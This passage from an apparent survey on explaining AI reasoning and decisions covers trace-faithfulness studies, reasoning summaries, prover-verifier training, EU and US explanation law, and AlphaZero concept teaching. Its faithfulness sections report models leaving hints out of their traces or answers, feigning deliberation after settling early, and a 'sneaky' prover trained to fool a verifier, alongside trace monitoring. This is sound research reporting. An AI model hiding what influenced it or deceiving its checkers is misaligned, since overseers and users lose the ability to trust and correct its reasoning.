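| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the raw traces, although a summary has to leave out much of the trace. When rating a summary, they had no raw trace to compare it with, so they could only rate how complete it seemed. The study uses this rating as a measure of faithfulness, but the rating doesn't show what the model computed.

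The four kinds of trace also differed in length, who wrote them and how much working they contained, so the accuracy results do not show that confusing text is good for a model. The models may have learned less from verified steps because those steps left out the search for the relevant facts.

### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

The ratings of mental demand and frustration come from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at the US space agency in the 1980s. It asks people to rate six aspects of a task they have just finished: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, each rating runs from 0 to 100. People also compare the six aspects in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and say which of the two contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an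 aspect becomes its weight:

overall workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Someone who chooses mental demand in all five of its pairs gives it a third of the total weight. Bhambri and colleagues used only mental demand, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and did not combine them.

NASA-TLX measures how hard a task felt, but cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load. Raw traces may have felt demanding because they were long, because they kept changing direction, or because rating five of them was tedious. The order of the ratings is probably more reliable than the significance tests. The paper reports that raw traces were significantly more demanding than verified steps, but not than summaries or explanations, despite gaps of more than 1.7 points. For the comparison with verified steps, it gives a p-value of 0.0004, but with 25 people in each group, the test statistic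 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

The study's main limitation is that no task required participants to use a trace. Laypeople could answer the questions unaided, and the study did not test whether readers could find a mistake or predict the model's next answer.

### What the raw trace leaves out

A raw trace may also omit what led to the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would include it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often failed this test. For some kinds of hint, the traces included the hint as little as 25 percent of the time.

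Later models can mention the hint much more often in the trace and still leave it out of the answer that users read. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports very large gaps between trace and answer for three models.

| Model | Trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These rates depend on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me*, one language model rated 69.7 percent of the traces faithful overall, while a combination of keyword matching and another model gave 82.6 percent. The traces were less faithful about hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's opinion, than about hints that involved breaking a rule. Even a trace that mentions every influence can mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. *Why Models Know But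 Don't Say* describes research on internal activations in which some models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out.

A summary can be less faithful than the raw trace because it adds its own omissions to those already in the trace. If the summarizing model drops a passing remark about the user's opinion, the reader gets a tidy argument for C. A summary also cannot restore an influence that the trace never mentioned.

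Readers are unlikely to notice when a step is missing from an AI's reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation in a picture, with the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning contained a planted fault. People reported an error 69 percent of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66 percent of the time when it included an invented detail, but only 39 percent of the time when it skipped an important step. They also reported an error 15.5 percent of the time when the reasoning was sound. A confident tone made them less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

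### What companies show users and what they keep

Leading developers mostly show users summaries of reasoning traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who build products on its open models not to show users the raw trace, because it might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as ChatGPT does, using a separate summarizer model that also blocks harmful content.

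Anthropic has gradually shown less of its models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace to the software that called it, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic said the summaries were a way of "preventing misuse". One possible misuse is training a competing model on the raw traces, which Bhambri and colleagues showed to be effective with small models. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text unless the developer requests a summary. These defaults apply to developers who connect their own software to Claude, and Anthropic's chat application may behave differently. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also gives outside developers only summaries, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

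The companies still use the full traces. OpenAI monitors them during training and deployment for signs that a model is acting unsafely or against the user's wishes. A company's researchers can therefore compare a summary with the full trace, but its customers cannot.

### Whether a trace helps people judge the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what users gain or lose from these choices. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so that few could work out the answer alone. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

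| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fully support this. People shown the raw trace accepted many more right answers than people shown only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. They judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same as people shown two-sided explanations. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

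People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They found raw traces helpful least often. When they did find a raw trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Perhaps this was because a muddled trace often accompanied a wrong answer. If so, a tidier summary would remove that clue.

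### Traces made of separate, linked steps

One remedy is to have the model write its reasoning in a form that suits a reader with limited working memory. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), the model divides its solution into steps that each restate whatever they depend on. It labels every part as a fact, a goal, a premise or a result, and records which earlier parts it uses. Applied to the bank's first rule, which refuses applicants with high debt and a short credit history, such a trace might read:

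- **Facts:** (1) The applicant earns €30,000. (2) She owes €13,500. (3) Her credit history is two years long.
- **Step A. Goal:** find her debt as a share of income. **Premise (from 1 and 2):** 13,500 / 30,000. **Result:** 45 percent.
- **Step B. Goal:** see whether the rule applies. **Premise (from 3 and A):** her debt is 45 percent of her income, which is over 40 percent, and her history is two years, which is under three. **Result:** the rule refuses her.

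A reader can check a step without remembering the calculation in an earlier one. Clicking on a premise highlights the parts it came from. If a reader corrects a step, the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest.

The models solved school mathematics problems at least as accurately with the format as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The largest model tested improved from 95.3 to 95.9 percent correct, and the smallest from 36.7 to 48.7 percent. But the structured solutions were about three times as long, partly because each step repeats its context.

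Schröppel then asked 80 people to check four solutions each, two right and two wrong, and to correct any mistakes. People with structured traces rated the system easier to use than people with ordinary traces did (6.09 out of 7, against 5.69) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). They judged 62 percent of the solutions correctly, against 68 percent for the other group, but the difference was not significant. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured traces recognized any of the mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones. That difference could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the structure helped people check the solutions. The extra length may have cancelled out any saving in memory.

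*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar mismatch when 50 people compared six formats. Some traces contained a planted error. The table shows the results for the three most popular formats.

| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | Reported an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
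| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |

Each person checked each format for errors only once, so the false alarms probably came from about five people for each structured format and two for plain steps. Everyone also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have carried over what they learned from one format to the next. The difference between plans and plain steps in how well people located errors is large enough to take seriously, yet people preferred the plans. The traces averaged only about four steps, so the results may not apply to a raw trace of several thousand words.

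### Training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check

Another remedy is to change how the model is trained. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

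The researchers, then at OpenAI, next trained two models against each other. A small "verifier" learned to score solutions by how likely they were to be correct. A much larger "prover" learned to write solutions that the verifier scored highly. The researchers instructed it to be either helpful and correct, or "sneaky" and wrong without being caught. After each round, they retrained the verifier on a mix of solutions that included the prover's latest sneaky ones.

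The reward for the prover depended on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions:

reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, while h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so V′ is 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the top solution is correct, its reward is 2. If the second is wrong, its reward is −1, because it was convincing but false. The other two get −1 even if they are correct. This pushes the prover to write solutions that the verifier can recognize as correct.

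Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge solutions within the same 45-second limit, without a calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds of training. By the end, they did about as well as they had with solutions from the model before training, although the trained model solved many more problems.

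The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds. This result comes from a flawed pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or improved with practice. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not when it had a ten-thousandth or an equal amount.

Training for readability made the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for checkable solutions solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a clear proof.

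Kim and Lee built such a translator with small models. Their solver was right 57.0 percent of the time, and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable was right only 22.3 percent of the time, perhaps partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, so a faithful translation could use an entirely different argument.

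### One text or several

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve models, and writing separate explanations for users. Kirchner and colleagues give another reason not to train the raw trace to suit readers. Doing so could encourage a model to hide its intentions, and the developers who monitor the model would lose a source of warnings.

Roytburg and colleagues argue instead that developers should treat traces as products in their own right, because other models may have to check them or learn from them. They gave partial traces from 12 models to weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helping the weaker models. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, and the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39, so a model can apparently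 be good at both. However, Kimi's traces were long and repetitive, which may be less of a problem for a weaker model than for a person with 45 seconds to read them.

Whether to show readers the model's reasoning trace or a separate text depends partly on what they need to find out. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish an account of how a model reasoned from a solution that a reader can verify. For a mathematics problem, the solution is enough, because if every step holds, it does not matter how the model found the answer. A separate text written for the user then makes sense, and a 20-point loss of accuracy is a good reason not to use the same text for the model's reasoning and for the user.

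Suppose a bank's language model rejected a loan applicant because of her postcode, but a separately written letter gave her debt as the reason. Even if every figure in the letter were correct, she would not know what to contest. Someone at the bank would have to compare the letter with the model's raw reasoning trace. Since the trace might not mention the postcode either, they would also have to rerun the application with a different postcode and see whether the decision changed.

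## What an EU court requires when a credit score is explained

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this means an explanation of what the company actually did with their data, in a form they can understand. For example, if a bank automatically refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, it must not tell her that the reason was her debt.

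### A refusal over ten euros a month

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too weak. The operator had obtained the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specializes in them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more.

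CK had received only a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". She could not work out from this why the operator had refused her. The score even suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The Vienna city council was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined to act, on the ground that the company had told CK enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

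- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation against other cases. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether "meaningful" information had to include this much, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if some of it was a trade secret.

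### What makes information meaningful

The Court of Justice began by comparing the word "meaningful" across the official language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese terms emphasize usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The English and German terms can mean either that the information is understandable or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information a company gives must be both understandable and useful.

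The Court then considered the purpose of the information, which is to help people affected by a fully automated decision exercise their rights to express their point of view and to contest the decision. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore found that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". Lawyers had disputed this for years because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding.

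A complex formula on its own does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The customer may not understand even a one-line formula, and she may give up on a description of 400 steps even if each one is clear. The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a formula, so a company can presumably include one with an explanation that is understandable without it.

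The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company must explain the system even if it is complicated. But the Court set no maximum length or reading level, and gave no test for whether an explanation is concise.

The Court's most practical suggestion for credit profiles like CK's is that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to state to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered it as one option and did not require it. A credit agency might also struggle to write one because it needs to know the score at which the phone operator refuses a customer, whereas a bank that runs its own model knows both the score and the cutoff.

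### Two letters about the same refusal

The invented loan refusal can show the difference. The following letter would probably fail:

> A neural network assessed your application using socio-demographic and financial data. It calculated p = σ(w · h(x) + b), where x contains your data, h(x) is the output of the network's middle layers, and w and b are fitted weights. The enclosed annex describes every step. Your result was p = 0.48. We approve applications with p ≥ 0.60, so we have refused yours.

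Everything in the explanation is true, but it combines both forms the Court rejected. The applicant does not learn which facts about her the bank used, so she cannot tell whether any of them is wrong.

This one has a much better chance:

> We refused your loan because our computer system estimated a 48 percent chance that you would repay it. We lend when the estimate is at least 60 percent. The system used your income (€30,000 a year), your steady job, your debts (€13,500), the length of your credit history (two years) and the payment you missed last spring. Your debts and your short credit history lowered the estimate most. With everything else the same, we would have approved the loan if your debts had been €9,000 or your credit history had been eight years long. We would still have refused it if you had not missed the payment. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision,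 you can write to us and a member of staff will review the decision.

The last sentence of the third paragraph could save the applicant some trouble. If she never missed a payment, she can have the record corrected, but she knows that this alone will not get her the loan. An even shorter letter containing only the €9,000 figure would probably not be enough, because she must also be able to understand which data the bank used.

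This is a prediction, since the Court published no model letter. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), read the judgment in much the same way two weeks after it appeared. It told the trade association for financial service providers to expect a high standard: a general description of how scoring works would probably not suffice, and the answer had to address the person's own case. The authority said companies could include statements about how different data would have changed the result, and warned that it could fine those that failed to answer properly.

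### Trade secrets and the fuller account

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must hand that part to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores that the Vienna expert wanted CK to have.

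One decision can therefore have two written explanations. The bank's applicant gets a page she can read, and an official may get the formula, the weights and other customers' records. The Court left the Austrian authorities to decide whether CK herself should see the formula, but they could not use secrecy as a reason to tell her nothing.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check whether the company's account was true. The Court of Justice answered only in part. CK can check that her personal data are correct, and the company must explain the procedure it "actually applied", including why its real assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent her. But the Court did not require the explanation to give her enough information to verify that procedure. She may have to rely on the authority, which can demand any information it needs for its work, even if the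 company claims it is secret.

An official who has a file of a neural network's several million weights knows no more about the refusal than the applicant does. To find out why she was refused, the official would still have to rerun her application with different data.

### Which decisions count

The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had ruled that a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. CK could therefore seek an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it was the phone operator that had refused her.

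A person is entitled to an explanation of a credit score only if someone has used the score in a decision that affected them. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose credit score had been looked up by a mail-order company. A low score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. A lower court thought this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that any actual decision had affected him. A customer who never sees the option to pay by invoice may find it hard to identify such a decision.

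The Austrian authority has been willing to intervene where a decision is clear. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 the authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer. The authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more.

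If a loan officer reads the bank's score and really decides for herself, the GDPR right may not apply. The EU's 2024 AI Act is meant to cover many such decisions.

### Instructions for the bank, reasons for the applicant

The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires different explanations for different readers. Article 13 sets out what a system's developer must tell the organization that uses it (the "deployer"). Article 86 sets out what the deployer must tell the person affected (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

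| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | The developer | The deployer, such as a bank |
| Written for | The deployer | The person affected by a decision |
| Content | How to use the system and interpret its output, how accurate it is, and its known risks | The role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" |
| Start date for credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026, with the complications below |

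The bank needs the first document to write the second. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the developer supplies the information and the deployer, here the bank, turns it into an answer, because the developer does not deal with the applicant. Someone at the bank must therefore translate error rates and instructions into reasons for one refusal. Nearly all the engineering students in the experiment with eye images failed at this task.

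The dates differ because the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so that article began to apply on the Act's general start date, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms.

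An applicant may not be able to do much with Article 86 in December 2026, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. The amendment also exempts operators of systems that are already on the market by then, unless the design changes significantly. On that wording, a private bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

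Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so an applicant refused by a fully automated decision would use the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason. The article mainly extends the right to refusals in which a human takes part, which are common in lending.

Two national courts have asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. One case, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), concerns a Bulgarian who did not pay his phone bills and objects to how the company automatically calculated its fees. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026), Smith thought that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet, partly because of timing.

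Official guidance may come sooner than a ruling. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC asked the EU to tell deployers how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In mid-2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that joint guidelines on the two laws were coming, possibly in final form by the end of the year.

### Four reasons in the United States

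American lenders have used a much simpler format for decades. Under Regulation B, they must give specific principal reasons for a decision, whether a person or a computer made it. Stating that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help an applicant.

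The commentary also suggests ways to choose them, such as picking the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The bank's SHAP scores come close to this, because their baseline is also an average. Three of the scores are negative, so the notice might read: "Amount of debt. Length of credit history. Missed payment." The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her.

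The applicant could read this in a few seconds and would notice a missed payment that never happened. She would not learn that debts of €9,000 would have been low enough, or that the missed payment made no difference to the outcome. The letter that would probably satisfy the Court of Justice is roughly ten times as long, and most of the extra length covers what she could change and how to object.

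A list of four reasons also explains more of the result in some models than in others. In the bank's network, three inputs account for everything that lowered the result. In a model with 300 inputs that each count a little, the top four might account for a tenth of what lowered it. Under the commentary, a lender may not omit a principal reason, but with so many small causes it is hard to tell which are principal.

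The figure of four happens to match Cowan's estimate for working memory, but the commentary gives no evidence for it.

### Evidence about readers

The Court of Justice derived its standard in the usual legal way, from the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR. The judgment cites no experiment on what people understand. Neither the GDPR articles it applied nor Article 86 requires a company to test its explanation on a customer first.

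An Austrian project did consult people outside the legal profession, through workshops with business and consumer organizations. Its report for the ministry responsible for consumer protection, *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), found that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions for complying with it, so after the workshops the project produced one manual for companies and another for consumers. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) tells consumers that they can use Article 86 from August 2026, which was reasonable to say before the amendment. Workshops can reveal what organizations want from an explanation, but a customer who is refused credit might still misread the explanation that results.

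A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could send volunteers one of the two letters above, or the American notice, with a planted error, such as a missed payment that the volunteer's character had actually made. They could then count how many people found the error, knew whether correcting it would change the decision, and could name a change that would. The results would give a judge deciding whether a letter was intelligible better evidence than their own impression as an expert reader.

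### When the short version misleads

CK's experience is also the best argument against simple explanations. A statement that the company weighed her data equally is very concise, and most people would think they understood it. Together with a good score, it would have led her to believe the operator had no reason to refuse her. The Court dealt with this by requiring an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but a customer who receives a clear, false letter has no obvious reason to complain.

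A true letter can mislead as well. The applicant may take the figure of €9,000 as a promise, spend a year repaying €4,500, and then find that the bank has retrained its network since the refusal, when the figure was correct. The bank could add warnings about retraining and changes in her income, but with each one the letter would become more like the kind of document the Court wanted to spare her.

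The company also chooses which changes to mention. If both her debts and her postcode had counted against her, the bank could mention only the debts and still be telling the truth. The duty to make clear which data it used gives her some protection, but much more when the model has five inputs than when it has 300. Grouping the inputs under headings such as "your payment record" keeps the letter short, but it also makes a questionable input easier to hide.

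Some legal scholars doubt that explanations to individuals are the right remedy. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people harmed by an algorithm want something done about it, and that outside audits could be more effective than individual explanations. The judgment allows both. An authority could take a few hundred of the bank's letters, change each applicant's data as the letter describes, and run the network again to see whether the refusals become approvals. It could then change the postcodes, which none of the letters mention, to see whether they also affect the decisions.

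## Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters, and explanation by dialogue

People may want to learn new ideas from an AI system, as well as find out why it made a decision, such as refusing a customer. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, yet players mostly use them to evaluate positions or moves, without learning the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and teach them to four grandmasters.

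### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had reported that many human chess concepts could be read from the program's neural network, although it had not been trained on human games. But that study looked for concepts that already had names, so it could not find new ones. Schut and colleagues therefore started from AlphaZero's choices. Before it moves, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it had rated lower, and looked for differences between them in the network's activations.

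They represent a concept as a vector v, which has one number for each unit in a layer and can be pictured as a direction in the space of the layer's activations. To score a position on the concept, they multiply each unit's activation by its number in v and add up the results. They then solve this problem:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Suppose a layer has three units, whose activations are (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) after the preferred move and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) after the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so it meets the condition. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 0.4 and 0.5, so it fails. Minimizing the sum sets most of the vector's numbers to zero, which keeps the concept concise. If the plan is to avoid something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

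They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drift away from human concepts in another strong chess network. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers. Neither finding shows that the unfamiliar directions are ideas a person could use.

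### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Before approaching any grandmasters, Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept was useful by teaching it to another network. For each concept's vector, they collected positions in which it separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

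To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in human games, then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 percent of them, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Because the test only compares games, it may pass an idea that grandmasters already understand but that rarely appears in the sampled games, perhaps because it is too risky to play against a human opponent.

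### The grandmasters' scores before and after

All four grandmasters were current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, different from those given to the others, in three phases:

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
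3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without AlphaZero's answers.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

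The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because any set of whole-puzzle gains that fits this pattern has a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error. The gain is probably not due to chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper suggests.

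Even if the gain was real, something other than the concepts could have caused it. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, but with only four per concept, the later ones could easily have been less difficult by chance. The players may also have learned from the second phase that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for surprising moves. The experiment had no control group, which could have studied random AlphaZero positions in the second phase, as some of the student networks did. It therefore shows that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its play, but not that they had learned the 13 concepts. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

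### Examples in place of a definition

The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move and later sacrificed a pawn in front of its own king.

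Schut and colleagues admit that the link between these two puzzles may not be obvious. They avoided definitions because describing a new idea in ordinary words tends to make it sound like an old one. Grandmasters can manage without a definition because they see a position in large, familiar chunks and often train on sets of puzzles with a shared theme. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four. The researchers suggest that less expert players may need a different kind of teaching.

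However, nobody knows what the players learned from the examples. A player who learned "look for a way to weaken the king before retreating" might do well on the new puzzles without understanding whatever the vector represents. Popowski and colleagues similarly found people using wrong ideas to predict social media feeds correctly.

### A model that does the teaching

Schut and colleagues proposed adding an interactive stage in which a player could try a move and see AlphaZero's reply. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea much further. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand the model itself through a conversation of several turns. The model takes the initiative, estimates what the person knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations to that estimate. The estimate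 can be as simple as a note in the conversation that the person is unfamiliar with gravitational waves, or as elaborate as a map of everything the person has understood so far.

A model with no information about its reader has to guess what to include in an explanation or else include everything, and neither works well for a complex subject. Through dialogue, it could work as a good teacher does, by finding out what the student can almost do alone and helping with the next step. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the zone of proximal development. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and set puzzles to suit. They also value understanding for its own sake, and fear that without it people will fall further behind the models they use.

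They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as circuits and attribution graphs, which look inside the model. These methods produce something that every reader can examine, but readers have to make sense of it themselves. A conversation can be different for every reader, which is its main advantage but also causes most of its drawbacks.

Kim and colleagues admit that a conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviour. Results are also hard to reproduce, because the person's replies are part of the method. Two people will ask different questions, and small changes in wording can change the model's answers. Developers therefore cannot easily improve the method with quick automatic tests, although another language model could stand in for the person during early work. The method also needs a cooperative model.

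### Replies to the objections

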